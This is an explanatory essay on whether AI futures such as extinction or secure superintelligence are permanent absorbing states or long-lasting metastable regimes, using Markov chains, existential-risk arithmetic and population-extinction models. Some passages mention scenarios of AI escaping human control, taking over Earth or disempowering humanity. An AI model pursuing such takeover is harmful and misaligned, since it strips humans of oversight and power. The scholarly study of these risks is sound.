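# Are Transformative AI Outcomes Absorbing States or Metastable Regimes?

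## The claim that humanity's future narrows to extinction or superintelligence

The claim that humanity's future narrows to extinction or superintelligence concerns the very long run. It holds that humanity must eventually either die out or build superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks) and become a civilisation so secure that nothing can destroy it. On this view, both outcomes are permanent and everything else, including the present world, is temporary. The claim shapes how people think about transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. If only these two outcomes can last, a treaty, a balance of power or a slow and muddled transition can at most postpone one of them.

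The reasoning behind the claim comes mainly from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His version is more hedged than the one that later became popular, and it rests on assumptions about probability and permanence that can be examined separately.

### A ball on a landscape

Ecologists and physicists have a vocabulary for this kind of question, which can be explained by picturing a ball on a landscape of hills and valleys, pushed about by small random knocks. The ball's position represents the *state* of the system at one moment, described by a few chosen variables, such as population, technological capability or who holds power. The lowest point of a valley is an *attractor*, which the ball moves towards and returns to after a small knock. The attractor's *basin of attraction* is all the starting points from which the ball would roll down to it. A *regime* is the set of states the ball visits when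 the slopes keep it in one neighbourhood for a long time. The slopes represent feedback, such as a government restoring order in response to unrest.

An attractor need not be permanent. A hard knock, or an unlucky run of small ones, can push the ball over a ridge into the next valley. A regime is metastable if it lasts far longer than the ordinary jostling but the ball eventually leaves it. An absorbing state is like a hole so deep that no knock can get the ball out. Someone who watches for a limited time cannot tell a deep valley from such a hole, because the ball stays put in both.

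Nobody has mapped which states of human civilisation are stable or how hard each one is to leave. Choosing which variables matter requires judgement, and new technology may change the barriers between states while civilisation is still moving.

### Four families of futures

In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) grouped possible futures by what happens to the level of technological development. He plotted that level over time, with a horizontal band for "the human condition", a pre-human zone below it and a posthuman zone above.

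In the first family, extinction, the line drops out of the band permanently. Bostrom uses "extinction" to mean that humans die out within roughly a hundred thousand years and leave no meaningful successor. If humans change into a new form of life that survives, he counts that as a transformation.

In recurrent collapse, a global civilisation breaks down, survivors rebuild it, and the new one breaks down in turn, so the line rises and falls inside the band indefinitely. Every collapse in the historical record was local and left other societies standing, so a repeating global collapse would be new. It would also need an unusual cause, one strong enough to bring down every advanced civilisation, including those that see it coming and take precautions, yet never strong enough to kill the whole species.

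A plateau is a line that levels off inside the band, either near the present level or somewhat above it. Bostrom finds little that could hold it there. Physical law appears to permit far more advanced forms of organisation. Technical difficulty explains a delay better than a permanent halt, as long as people can divide the work into feasible steps. A decision to stop would have to bind every country and every clandestine laboratory for tens of thousands of years. His scepticism rests on what he calls the Technological Completion Conjecture, which holds that if research never effectively ceases, humanity will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. He compares research to pouring sand into a box, where the pourer chooses which corner fills first but the whole box fills if the pouring continues.

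The last family, posthumanity, covers any condition with at least one of several features, including a population above a trillion, a life expectancy above 500 years, a large share of people with cognitive capacities well beyond the present human maximum, or any other change as profound as these. Superintelligence is one way to reach such a condition, but Bostrom also discusses running scanned human brains as software and ordinary economic growth that continues for long enough. The popular claim that superintelligence is the alternative to extinction is therefore narrower than the category it came from.

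Bostrom then argues that the human condition is a thin band among all possible levels of development, and that the longer the period considered, the less likely civilisation is to stay inside the band throughout. In a talk five years later, *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, Bostrom (2014) called the human condition "a kind of metastable region" on a scale of capability. Civilisation may fluctuate there for a while, but eventually it leaves, either downwards if numbers fall below the minimum viable population, or upwards to technological maturity and the settlement of space.

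### The argument and its premises

The argument for two final outcomes needs three premises, though Bostrom did not number them. The "middle" refers to both recurrent collapse and plateau.

1. In every period there is some chance that civilisation leaves the middle for extinction or for posthumanity.
2. That chance does not shrink towards zero fast enough for the middle to last for ever.
3. Extinction and posthumanity are both permanent.

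It follows that, with probability one, the future reaches one of the two ends and remains there.

The argument depends on an easily overlooked premise about shrinking chances, because a risk that never disappears does not by itself guarantee an exit from the middle. Bostrom cites the philosopher John Leslie's estimate of a 30 per cent chance that humanity fails to survive the next five centuries. Leslie's figure rests partly on a disputed probabilistic argument about doomsday, so it serves here only as an illustration. Suppose that the chance of leaving the middle is 30 per cent in every period of five centuries. The chance of still being there after 10,000 years is then about one in 1,250, and it keeps falling towards zero. If the chance of leaving instead starts at 30 per cent and halves in each successive period, some risk always remains, but the probability of never leaving is about 51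 per cent.

Other sections discuss the evidence on each premise. Those on metastable regimes, multiple equilibria, field and laboratory evidence, long transients and the endings of regimes cover whether a long-lasting condition always has some chance of ending, and the section on intermediate regimes covers the same question for particular political arrangements around AI. The sections on metastable regimes and lock-in discuss whether that chance can shrink fast enough. The sections on absorbing states, the varieties of superintelligence and recoverable regimes cover permanence, including its mathematics.

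Bostrom's phrase "with probability one" applies to recurrent collapse. He writes that once that pattern breaks, it might turn into one of the other families of scenarios, which include a plateau. Concluding that only two outcomes remain therefore requires ruling out a lasting plateau as well, and he is more cautious about that.

### Bostrom's qualifications

Bostrom concedes that a plateau might have "a bit more staying power" than a cycle of collapses, because it is compatible with complete stasis. His example is a very stable political system that uses greatly increased powers of surveillance and population control and chooses to keep things as they are. Such a system would count against the premise about shrinking chances, because if it became better at preventing its own overthrow with each generation, the probability of exit could fall quickly enough for it to last indefinitely.

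This example is in tension with an earlier passage of the same paper, where Bostrom suggested that worldwide mind control, or surveillance used to steer human development, might change life so deeply that the result would itself count as posthuman. Classifying the surveillance state as posthuman preserves the two-outcome conclusion, but it puts a permanent tyranny and a flourishing spacefaring civilisation in the same category. This makes the claim harder to refute and much less informative about what will happen.

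Bostrom's other qualification is that a posthuman civilisation might later revert to a human condition, whereas extinction is permanent. He thinks the yearly probability of reversion may decline, for the same reasons that the risk of extinction may decline. Superintelligent planning could anticipate threats, and self-sustaining colonies in several solar systems would limit the damage from any one disaster. A civilisation that has already developed the most dangerous technologies and survived them also has fewer such dangers ahead of it.

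Those are respectable reasons to expect a posthuman civilisation to last a long time, but permanence requires more. If it faced a constant chance per century of collapse or death, however small, it would eventually end, by the same reasoning that rules out the intermediate outcomes. Since extinction is irreversible, it would then be the only lasting outcome. A posthuman civilisation can be permanent only if its chance of collapse or death falls fast enough over time, and the two-outcome argument depends on this not happening in the intermediate states. Anyone who accepts the argument therefore has to explain why foresight and control would protect an advanced civilisation indefinitely but not a stagnant one. Dispersal through space is the best candidate for such a difference. Surveillance and planning don't explain it, because a stagnant regime could use them too.

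### The balance beam

Many people met the idea in a long introduction to superintelligence published in 2015 by Wait But Why, a popular website of illustrated essays. It pictures each species wobbling along a balance beam, with extinction on one side, where 99.9 per cent of all species so far have landed. On the other side is "species immortality", which would make a species "impervious to extinction forever", but no species on Earth has yet been intelligent enough to reach it. The essay argues that superintelligence makes that side reachable for the first time, and that its arrival will probably knock humanity off the beam in one direction or the other.

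The essay says Bostrom believes that immortality is just as much an attractor as extinction, but gives no reference at that point. Bostrom's own wording is weaker. In the 2014 talk, he described extinction as an attractor state and said that an intergalactic civilisation could keep going "with high probability". The 2009 paper explicitly allows for reversion. The essay also uses "attractor" to mean a state from which nothing returns, whereas in the ordinary sense a large enough disturbance can push a system out of an attractor.

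The two pictures also differ about the present. A walker on a beam has nothing holding him in place, so any wobble he fails to correct becomes a fall. A metastable region has feedback that counters shocks, so a civilisation can absorb many of them and stay roughly where it is. Both pictures imply an eventual exit, but they suggest very different waiting times. The waiting time depends on this feedback, which the beam picture leaves out.

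The stronger reading also appeared elsewhere. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015), a profile of Bostrom, reported that he "favors the far ends of possibility", with humanity either transcendent or gone. That is a fair summary of what he considers likely, but it doesn't address whether transcendence could end.

Bostrom's early work also allowed for more than two outcomes. In *Predictions from Philosophy?*, written in the late 1990s, he asked whether the paths of advanced civilisations converge, and proposed that they may run along "tracks", courses of development that a civilisation rarely leaves once on them. He reasoned that greater technological power would make the world conform more closely to the basic aims of whoever holds influence, so a few such aims might produce a few attractors. His candidates included maximal pleasure, maximal reproduction and maximal practical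 utility, and annihilation was a further possibility. He said he did not endorse any of these particular claims. On this account, the number of final outcomes is open and depends on how many basic values survive among the powerful.

### Who expects few outcomes, and who expects continuity

Expert opinion now divides along similar lines, though over much shorter periods. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, a 2026 conference paper by Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, sorts published views into three groups. The *dominance* doctrine holds that whoever first builds superintelligence will gain a military and economic lead so large that no rival can resist, and may then maintain an unassailable world order. The paper places Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote *Situational Awareness*, in this group. The *extinction* doctrine, which the paper associates with the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky,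 expects humanity to lose control of superintelligence and either die out or permanently lose its power. Supporters of the *replacement* doctrine, such as the AI scientist Yann LeCun, expect AI to take over some or most human tasks while separate states and a recognisable economy survive.

The dominance and extinction doctrines both predict few and very lasting outcomes, but neither matches the two-outcome claim. A world order under one victorious state need not be a secure civilisation for everyone, and the extinction doctrine also covers futures in which humans survive in permanent subjection. The replacement doctrine predicts continuity, but its adherents are mostly talking about the coming decades. A person can expect the present order to outlast the arrival of advanced AI and still agree with Bostrom that it will not last a hundred thousand years.

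Amadori and colleagues acknowledge that many experts hedge between the groups. They cite Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, under all three headings, for arguing that democracies should keep a lead in AI, for estimating a 10 to 25 per cent chance of catastrophe (including from deliberate misuse), and for an essay about a future in which AI cures most diseases and the existing geopolitical order largely survives.

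## Absorbing states: outcomes that cannot be left

The argument that civilisation must end in extinction or permanent security corresponds exactly to an absorbing Markov chain in probability theory. A Markov chain describes a system that moves between states in steps, with probabilities that depend only on its present state. An absorbing state is one that the system never leaves once it enters. A chain is absorbing if the system can reach an absorbing state from every other state in a finite number of steps. Those other states are called transient.

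If the number of states is finite, these conditions guarantee that the system ends in an absorbing state. For example, if every transient state has at least a 5 per cent chance of absorption in the next step, the chance that the system has not been absorbed after *n* steps is at most 0.95 to the power *n*, which shrinks towards zero as *n* grows.

### A worked example

The example below is a chain with four states and ten-year steps. Two of the states, extinction and a secure civilisation, are absorbing. The other two are the present world and a managed regime in which governments enforce limits on AI. The probabilities illustrate the method and are not forecasts.

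| From | To present | To managed regime | To extinction | To security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Managed regime | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Security | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Let *x* be the probability of eventual extinction starting from the present, and *y* the same probability starting from the managed regime. Looking one step ahead gives two equations:

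*x* = 0.80*x* + 0.10*y* + 0.04

*y* = 0.05*x* + 0.90*y* + 0.01

The solution is *x* = 1/3 and *y* = 4/15. The same method gives the waiting time, because each wait is one step plus the average wait from the state the system moves to next. Starting from the present, the system takes an average of 13.3 steps, or 133 years, to reach either end.

Calculations for larger chains use matrices. Let Q hold the probabilities of moving between transient states and R the probabilities of moving from transient to absorbing ones. The matrix N = (I − Q)⁻¹, where I is the identity matrix, gives the average number of steps the system spends in each transient state. Each row of N corresponds to a starting state, and its sum is the average number of steps before absorption. The product NR gives the probability of ending in each absorbing state. In the example, a system starting from the present spends an average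 of 6.67 steps there and another 6.67 in the managed regime. Multiplying those figures by the per-step extinction risks of 0.04 and 0.01 and adding the results gives the same 1/3 probability of extinction as before.

If every exit from the managed regime becomes ten times rarer, the probability per step of returning to the present falls to 0.005, of extinction to 0.001 and of security to 0.004. The exits keep the same proportions, so the chance of eventual extinction stays at 1/3, but the mean wait rises to 733 years. If the exits are a thousand times rarer than in the original table, the wait is about 67,000 years and the chance of extinction is still 1/3. Even if all its premises hold, the narrowing argument therefore establishes where the system ends up, but not when.

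The probabilities of the final outcomes stay the same only because all three exits became rarer by the same factor. If the regime makes extinction ten times rarer and doesn't change the other two exits, the chance of eventual extinction falls from 33 to 28 per cent.

Setting the exit probability to exactly zero changes the result much more. The managed regime then becomes a third absorbing state, and a system starting from the present ends there with probability 50 per cent, in security with 30 per cent and in extinction with 20 per cent. The final probabilities would be different if the exit probability were one in a billion, even though no finite historical record could distinguish that from zero.

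### A leak in the secure state

Suppose next that security is very durable but not permanent. If the secure civilisation in the original table has a probability of 0.001 per step of slipping back to the present, it lasts 10,000 years on average. Extinction is now the only absorbing state, and the system can reach it from every other state, so extinction is eventually certain.

The mean wait for that end is 20,400 years, made up of an average of two secure periods of 10,000 years each plus 400 years outside them.

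### How fast the risk must fall

Eventual catastrophe is not certain if the yearly risk shrinks fast enough. Let *r*₁, *r*₂ and so on be the risk of catastrophe in each successive year, given survival until then. The probability of surviving *n* years is the product (1 − *r*₁)(1 − *r*₂)…(1 − *r*ₙ). If each yearly risk is below one, the probability of surviving forever is positive if and only if the yearly risks add up to a finite sum.

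Both directions have short proofs. Since 1 − *r* is at most e⁻ʳ, the probability of survival is at most e raised to minus the sum of the risks. If that sum grows without limit, the probability goes to zero. If the sum is finite, the risks remaining after some year total less than one half. The chance of a later catastrophe is then below one half, so a civilisation that reaches that year has a better than even chance of lasting for ever.

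A yearly risk that falls towards zero may still fall too slowly to leave a civilisation any chance of surviving for ever. If the yearly risks are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the chance of surviving *n* years is 1/(*n* + 1), which approaches zero as *n* grows. But if the risks are the squares of those fractions, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the chance of surviving for ever is 1/2.

More realistic numbers show how misleading a comparison over a short period can be. The *Stern Review*, a study of the economics of climate change, put the chance of extinction at a constant 0.1 per cent a year. Matthew Rendall points out in *Extinction risk and longtermism* that this implies a 99.3 per cent chance of extinction within 5,000 years. The table compares that assumption with a risk that starts at 1 per cent a year but falls by 2 per cent of its value each year.

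| Chance of surviving | Constant 0.1% a year | 1% at first, falling by 2% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 90% | 65% |
| 500 years | 61% | 61% |
| 5,000 years | 0.7% | 61% |
| 10,000 years | 0.005% | 61% |
| For ever | 0 | 61% |

The falling risks add up to about 0.5, and nearly all the danger comes in the first two centuries. The falling risk is the higher of the two for more than a hundred years, and it gives the better chance of having survived only after about 500 years.

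### Will the risk fall?

The philosopher Toby Ord used this arithmetic to set a goal for humanity, which he called existential security. In *The Precipice* (2020), quoted in *What is existential security*, he defined it as "a place where existential risk is low and stays low". By existential risk he meant a threat to humanity's long-term potential, which includes extinction, unrecoverable collapse and permanent dystopia. He compared the total risk over all future time to a budget that each generation draws on. At a constant 1 per cent per century, humanity would last another hundred centuries on average. If the risk started at 1 per cent and fell by a tenth each century, the chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe would be above 90 per cent.

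Ord gave two reasons why such a decline may be easier than it sounds. Better institutions and a better understanding of the dangers reduce risk in many later centuries, so constant effort could make risk fall over time. The number of new man-made dangers may also be limited, if technology eventually reaches a ceiling.

*What is existential security* adds that a finite future relaxes the condition. If the last stars die in a trillion years, a constant risk of one in 100 trillion a year adds up to only about 1 per cent. A civilisation facing that risk would not strictly be in an absorbing state, but it would probably last as long as physics allowed, which is as good as permanence for practical purposes. It would still have to keep its annual risk extraordinarily low for that whole period.

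Many people who worry about existential risk believe that it is high now and will soon drop. The Effective Altruism Forum's reference entry *Time of perils* defines the term as a hypothetical period of unusually high existential risk. In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad challenged the belief that we are living in such a period. He disputed the view that reducing existential risk has astronomical value, which he argued depends on the danger being brief. At a constant risk of 20 per cent per century, humanity can expect only four more centuries. Its chance of surviving a perilous period at that level of risk is 64 per cent if the period lasts two centuries and about one in 70,000 if it lasts fifty.

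The risk that remains after a time of perils also matters. Thorstad's model keeps this risk constant, at levels as low as 0.01 per cent per century. Even at that level, catastrophe would eventually be certain, after about a million years on average. A time of perils could therefore end, as supporters of the hypothesis expect, without civilisation reaching an absorbing state.

Thorstad doubted that the danger would be brief. If technology made the present dangerous, more powerful technology might make the future more so. The usual answer, associated with the astronomer Carl Sagan, is that humanity will become wiser, but Thorstad found little explanation of how wisdom would reduce risk by the required factor. Political unity, for instance, would give decision-makers a reason to care about everyone instead of one nation. But for a country with 5 per cent of the world's population, joining a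 unified world could make its leaders value survival at most twenty times as much, and the hypothesis needs a far larger change.

Thorstad took Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic argument more seriously. Aschenbrenner's growth model divides society into a sector that produces consumption and one that produces safety. As people grow richer, extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters more. An optimal society therefore moves resources into safety, and under certain conditions it does so fast enough that risk falls exponentially towards zero. This mechanism could satisfy the finite-sum condition. Thorstad objected that the model treats consumption as the source of danger, whereas the dangers that worry most pessimists, such as engineered pandemics and misaligned AI, come from technology. Safety research can also be hazardous, since a technique for deflecting asteroids away from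 Earth could also send one towards it. Moreover, societies don't allocate resources optimally. Safety benefits every country, so each has an incentive to leave the expense to others.

Settling space may be a better route to permanence, but only if the settlements do not share a persistent risk of destruction. Suppose each settlement has an independent 10 per cent chance of destruction per century, and civilisation starts with one settlement, adds another every century and rebuilds any it loses. The chance of losing all of them in the same century falls from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, then 0.1 per cent, and so on, so the probability of surviving for ever is 89 per cent. If there is also a one-in-a-million chance per century of a catastrophe that destroys every settlement, civilisation is certain to end eventually, though this takes 100 million years on average.

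Thorstad's objection concerned this kind of shared danger. He cited Ord's estimates of one in ten thousand for natural existential risk over the next century and one in six for existential risk of all kinds. He thought colonies would help with asteroids, but saw little reason to think a superintelligent machine able to take over Earth would fail to reach Mars. He accepted that settlements many light years apart might protect distant descendants, but expected this to take many millennia. In *Space settlement and the time of perils* (2024), Rendall disputes Thorstad's treatment of space but shares some of his pessimism, suspecting that humanity is doomed in the long run without "a real game-changer".

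The researcher Carl Shulman argued the opposite in a 2022 comment, saying that the rate of catastrophe would probably approach zero within a few centuries if civilisation survived. He expected cheap detection and sterilisation to stop biological threats, local production to make recovery from disruption easier, and aligned AI to block misaligned AI. He thought AI police might enforce treaties against weapons of mass destruction for billions of years. He also thought the world was likely to end up in some stable arrangement, "bouncing around until it does".

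Much of this case rests on AI. Thorstad acknowledges in a footnote that AI might end the time of perils by putting civilisation under a single entity able to manage the risks, but he deliberately leaves that question for another occasion. His objections are therefore strongest against the claim that risk will fall rapidly without transformative AI. They are weaker against the claim that risk will eventually fall, which is all that permanence requires if civilisation survives until then.

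Shulman also drew on a result by the economist Martin Weitzman about averaging over uncertain rates. Suppose someone thinks the yearly risk is equally likely to be 1 per cent or 0.01 per cent. The average is about 0.5 per cent, and a constant risk at that rate would leave a 0.6 per cent chance of surviving a thousand years. Averaging the two survival probabilities instead gives 45 per cent, because nearly all the surviving worlds are ones where the risk was low all along. A moderate credence in low risk is therefore enough for a high expected lifespan, but not for permanence, because either constant rate eventually proves fatal. Any chance of surviving for ever requires some credence that the yearly risks add up to a finite total.

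The dispute has since turned to how likely that possibility is. In *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog accepted that even a constant risk of 0.001 per cent per thousand years leaves only a 0.0045 per cent chance of lasting a billion years. But he argued that people should give some weight to a future with almost no risk, and that advanced AI makes such a future plausible. In *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025), Thorstad answered that this hypothesis combines several strong claims: risk is very high now, starts falling within a few centuries, drops by perhaps four or five orders of magnitude, and then stays low without exception for a million or a billion years. He argued that such a combination should have a very low prior probability. The philosopher Richard Chappell, commenting on the same post, found Shulman's case reasonably plausible and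 thought Thorstad's own assumptions were the extreme ones.

Thorstad is right that each extra claim lowers the probability, but permanence does not need all of them. For example, the present risk need not be high. Permanence depends mainly on the last claim, that risk will stay low. That claim is also the hardest to test, because a few safe centuries would be compatible both with risks that add up to a finite sum over time and with a small constant risk.

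### Permanent under which description?

Extinction is undoubtedly absorbing for humans, and it seems to be the only state for which this is certain. Whether it is also absorbing for civilisation depends on how one describes the state.

In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025), the philosopher William MacAskill thought it more than 50 per cent likely that, if humans died out but most other mammals survived, another species would develop advanced intelligence and rebuild civilisation in the hundreds of millions of years before Earth becomes uninhabitable. If none did, he put the chance that aliens would eventually settle this part of the cosmos at about 50 per cent. If both chances are taken as one half, the region stays empty for good in about a quarter of cases. Human extinction is an absorbing state in the chain, but the absence of civilisation from this region probably is not.

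These are rough guesses about events with no precedent. *Better futures*, the Forethought collection that includes the essay, points out in its notes that the most likely causes of human extinction would also threaten the planet's long-term habitability. It adds that if AI wiped out humanity, the resulting AI civilisation would plausibly keep aliens away.

In the AI case, the classification depends heavily on how the outcome is described. MacAskill expects that an AI that disempowered or killed humanity would probably go on to build a growing civilisation of its own. Someone tracking whether humans are alive would record a permanent extinction if it killed them all, but someone tracking whether any technological civilisation exists would record no interruption and might even classify the outcome as a secure civilisation with superintelligence.

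The philosopher Hilary Greaves argues in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that the replacement of *Homo sapiens* by a descendant species, or by AI, need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view. A claim that an outcome is permanent therefore needs to specify what persists. A state can last more easily if it is described broadly, because more changes can happen within it.

### Risks that change continuously

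The worked chain uses fixed steps and fixed probabilities. In a continuous-time Markov chain, transitions can happen at any moment, and each has an intensity that can change with time. The intensity is the probability of the transition in a very short interval, divided by the length of that interval. The chance of surviving to a given date is e raised to minus the total intensity accumulated by then, so the finite-sum condition becomes a requirement that this total approach a finite limit as time goes on.

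A modeller with actuarial training has applied this method to Ord's estimates. The model has one living state and eleven absorbing states, one for each kind of catastrophe. The modeller used Ord's figures for the next hundred years, including 10 per cent for unaligned AI and 0.1 per cent for nuclear war, and assumed how each risk changes over time. For instance, the risk of a supervolcano stays constant, while the risk from climate change doubles every decade. The model gives a total risk of 17.8 per cent over the century and a mean time to catastrophe of 194 years.

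One advantage of the method is that it handles competing risks correctly. Nuclear war is the first catastrophe in 0.095 per cent of the model's futures, but removing it lowers the century's total risk by only 0.082 percentage points, because some of those futures still have a different catastrophe later in the century.

The 194-year mean deserves less confidence. About half of it comes from the period after the first century, for which the modeller assumed no climate risk and a constant AI risk. The specification is also inconsistent. The AI risk is supposed to double every five years, but the stated starting intensity reproduces Ord's 10 per cent and the 194-year mean only if the risk doubles every ten years. A five-year doubling matched to the same 10 per cent gives a mean of roughly 150 years.

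The model also has no secure state, so its assumptions make catastrophe certain. Unlike models of repeated collapse, it leaves out collapses from which people recover. It treats Ord's estimates as known rates, although they partly reflect uncertainty about those rates. As with Weitzman's averages, ignoring that uncertainty makes the risk compound too quickly.

The model's most consequential assumption is that every existential risk is memoryless, meaning that the chance of a transition depends on the present state, and perhaps the date, but not on how the system got there or how long it has been there. This suits an asteroid impact but fits a government much less well, because a government can learn from past crises, build up its police or slowly lose the loyalty of its officials. Modellers can restore some of this memory by adding states, such as a world at war or one that is three degrees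 warmer, but they then have to estimate many more probabilities.

In the worked example, the managed regime has a 10 per cent chance of ending each decade, however long it has lasted. Suppose instead the regime strengthens with age, so this chance starts at 10 per cent and halves every decade. About 81 per cent of such regimes would then never end, and the chain would have a third permanent outcome.

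## Metastable regimes: outcomes that last long but end

A colony of animals on an island with limited food is certain to die out eventually, even if conditions on the island never change, because given unlimited time a run of bad luck will kill the last animals before they breed. In simple models, the average time to extinction ranges from a few generations to many times the age of the universe, depending largely on how many animals the island can feed. A modeller who uses a Markov chain has to assume the chance of leaving each state. With a population model, the modeller can calculate that chance from the births and deaths of individuals, and so learn what makes a regime last.

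### A trap at zero

In a birth-death process, the state is the number of individuals, *n*, which rises by one at each birth and falls by one at each death. Zero is an absorbing state because a population with no members and no immigrants cannot recover.

*Stochastic models of population extinction* (Ovaskainen and Meerson, 2010) reviews several processes of this kind. One is a simple logistic model, which epidemiologists also use for infections that people can catch repeatedly. Each individual dies at a constant rate, so time can be measured in average lifetimes. Each gives birth at *R*(1 − *n*/*N*) times that rate, where *n* is the current population, *R* is the ratio of births to deaths when the population is small, and *N* is the population at which crowding stops births.

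Births and deaths balance at *N*(1 − 1/*R*) individuals, which is about 33 if *R* = 1.5 and *N* = 100. A population half that size has five births for every four deaths, so it tends to recover. In an equation that ignored chance, the population would stay at about 33 forever.

When the model includes chance, extinction is the only permanent outcome. The *quasi-stationary distribution* describes the long period before extinction. It gives the probability of each population size given that the population is still alive, and by definition these conditional probabilities do not change over time.

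*Quasi-stationary distributions and population processes* (Méléard and Villemonais, 2011) proves that a population that starts from this distribution has a constant risk of extinction. Let *S*(*t*) be the chance of surviving to time *t*. A population that has survived that long has the same distribution of sizes as at the start, so its chance of surviving for a further time *s* is *S*(*s*). Therefore *S*(*t* + *s*) = *S*(*t*)*S*(*s*). Since extinction is certain, *S*(*t*) must equal e^(−θ*t*) for some constant rate θ, and the mean remaining lifetime is 1/θ however old the population is. The paper connects this result with mortality data. In some cases the death rate levels off among the very old, although demographers long assumed that it rises exponentially with age.

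The same result implies that the memoryless assumption behind Markov chains is reasonable for a whole regime only if the regime has had time to settle and its rules stay the same.

### Why size buys so much time

To die out, a population must fall from its balance point to zero, even though births are more likely than deaths at every size in between. The chance that any one dip reaches zero is roughly the product of the death-to-birth ratios at those sizes. Doubling *N* doubles the number of ratios in the product without changing their range, so it roughly squares a chance that was already small. For large *N*, the mean time to extinction therefore contains the factor exp[*N*(ln *R* − 1 + 1/*R*)].

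The full formula in Ovaskainen and Meerson multiplies this by *R*/(*R* − 1)² and by the square root of 2π/*N*, which matter much less. For *R* = 1.5 it gives these results:

| Ceiling *N* | Balance point | Exponential factor | Mean time to extinction, in average lifetimes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 33 | 1,400 | 2,000 |
| 200 | 67 | 1.8 million | 2.0 million |
| 400 | 133 | 3.4 trillion | 2.6 trillion |

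If an average lifetime is one year, a population with a ceiling of only 400 would last more than 180 times the age of the universe. The margin of births over deaths matters just as much. With a ceiling of 100, the exponential factor is 240 million at *R* = 2 but only 1.6 at *R* = 1.1.

Measles is a real example of a size threshold. It persists in cities of more than about 250,000 to 500,000 people, according to *Seasonality and the persistence and invasion of measles* (Conlan and Grenfell, 2007). In smaller communities it can die out by chance when cases are low between epidemics, even if each case would on average cause more than one other, and it returns only when someone brings it in from outside.

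Persistence in their simulations depended on birth rate as well as community size. Raising the birth rate from 20 to 30 per thousand a year gave the virus more children to infect but made local extinction more likely, because a stronger two-year epidemic cycle produced deeper troughs. At 40 per thousand, the cycle became annual, the troughs were shallower, and measles could persist in much smaller communities.

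### Shocks that hit everyone

The exponential protection depends on each individual's luck being independent of the others'. In a large population, one animal's early death makes little difference because others happen to live longer. A drought does not average out this way because it lowers every animal's chances at once.

Lande (1993), in *Risks of Population Extinction from Demographic and Environmental Stochasticity and Random Catastrophes*, compared the two kinds of chance in a model where a population grows at an average rate *r* until it reaches a maximum *K*. When chance acts on each individual separately, the variance of the growth rate is *V*₁/*n*, where *n* is the population size, so it shrinks as the population grows. The mean time to extinction then rises roughly as e^(*aK*)/*K*, where *a* = 2*r*/*V*₁. When the environment changes all individuals' growth rates together, the variance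 is *V*ₑ at every population size, and the mean time to extinction rises only as *K*^*c*, where *c* = 2*r*/*V*ₑ − 1.

The table shows the results of Lande's formulas for a population that grows by about 10 per cent a year (*r* = 0.1), with *V*₁ = 1 and *V*ₑ = 0.1.

| Maximum population *K* | Mean lifetime with separate chances only | Mean lifetime with shared fluctuations only |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20,000 years | 900 years |
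| 100 | 210 million years | 1,900 years |
| 200 | 5 × 10¹⁶ years | 3,900 years |

Going from 100 to 200 animals multiplies the lifetime by more than 200 million in one case and doubles it in the other. The lifetime also rises as a power of *K* when sudden catastrophes kill a fixed proportion of the population.

Lande nonetheless thought earlier writers had been too pessimistic about shared shocks. If *V*ₑ in the table were 0.05, *c* would be 3 and a population of 100 would last 4.4 million years on average. Some of the pessimism came from models that in effect assumed a negative long-run growth rate. In those models, the lifetime rises only with the logarithm of *K*, so even an enormous population does not last long.

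Lande's method extrapolates from ordinary fluctuations to the rare, large ones that cause extinction. Ovaskainen and Meerson point out that this is reliable only when the population grows slowly. They also show that if the fluctuations are strong and bad conditions last longer than a population needs to recover, the mean time to extinction hardly depends on *K*.

The extreme case is a disaster that kills everyone. If it strikes at a constant rate *d*, the population's mean lifetime cannot exceed 1/*d*, however large the population is. A social regime's protection therefore depends on how many of its parts can fail independently. A thousand garrisons that take orders from one capital offer much less protection than a thousand independent ones, and institutions that all ran on copies of one AI system would have the same weakness.

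### Escape from a valley

Similar mathematics governs a ball in a valley. Let *U*(*x*) be the height of the landscape at position *x*. The ball slides downhill at a speed equal to the slope, while random knocks of strength *s* push it about. In symbols, d*x* = −*U*′(*x*)d*t* + *s* d*W*, where d*W* is the random push during a very short time d*t*. When the knocks are weak, Kramers' formula gives the mean time the ball takes to reach the next valley:

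*T* ≈ 2π / √(*U*″(*a*) |*U*″(*b*)|) × exp(2Δ*U*/*s*²)

Here *a* is the bottom of the valley, *b* is the top of the ridge, Δ*U* is the difference in height between them, and *U*″ measures how sharply the landscape curves.

The landscape *U* = *x*⁴/4 − *x*²/2 has valleys at −1 and 1 and a ridge between them at 0. The ridge is 1/4 higher than the valley floors, and the curvature is 2 at the valley floors and −1 at the ridge. For noise *s*, the formula gives a mean escape time of about 4.4 exp(0.5/*s*²). The escape time is about 1,150 units at *s* = 0.3 and 1.2 million at *s* = 0.2, so cutting the noise by a third makes it about a thousand times longer.

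*Kramers' law* (Berglund, 2011) explains the exponential by dividing time into equal windows. In each window the ball has roughly the same small chance *p* of getting over the ridge, because after a failed attempt it rolls back towards the bottom and starts again. It therefore needs about 1/*p* attempts on average. When the noise is weak, the waiting time is exponentially distributed, as is the lifetime of a population in its quasi-stationary state. Physicists used the formula for decades before mathematicians fully proved its multidimensional version in 2004.

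Experimenters have also observed such escapes. *Optical Tweezers* (2020), a tutorial on trapping small objects with light, describes how Simon and colleagues, and later McCann and colleagues, confirmed the theory with a microscopic particle in an optical trap. Rondin and colleagues used a levitated nanoparticle to test a further prediction, that escape is fastest at an intermediate level of friction. *Levitated Nanoparticles for Microscopic Thermodynamics* (2018) reports that the escape rate peaked at the friction level predicted from the measured shape of the double valley.

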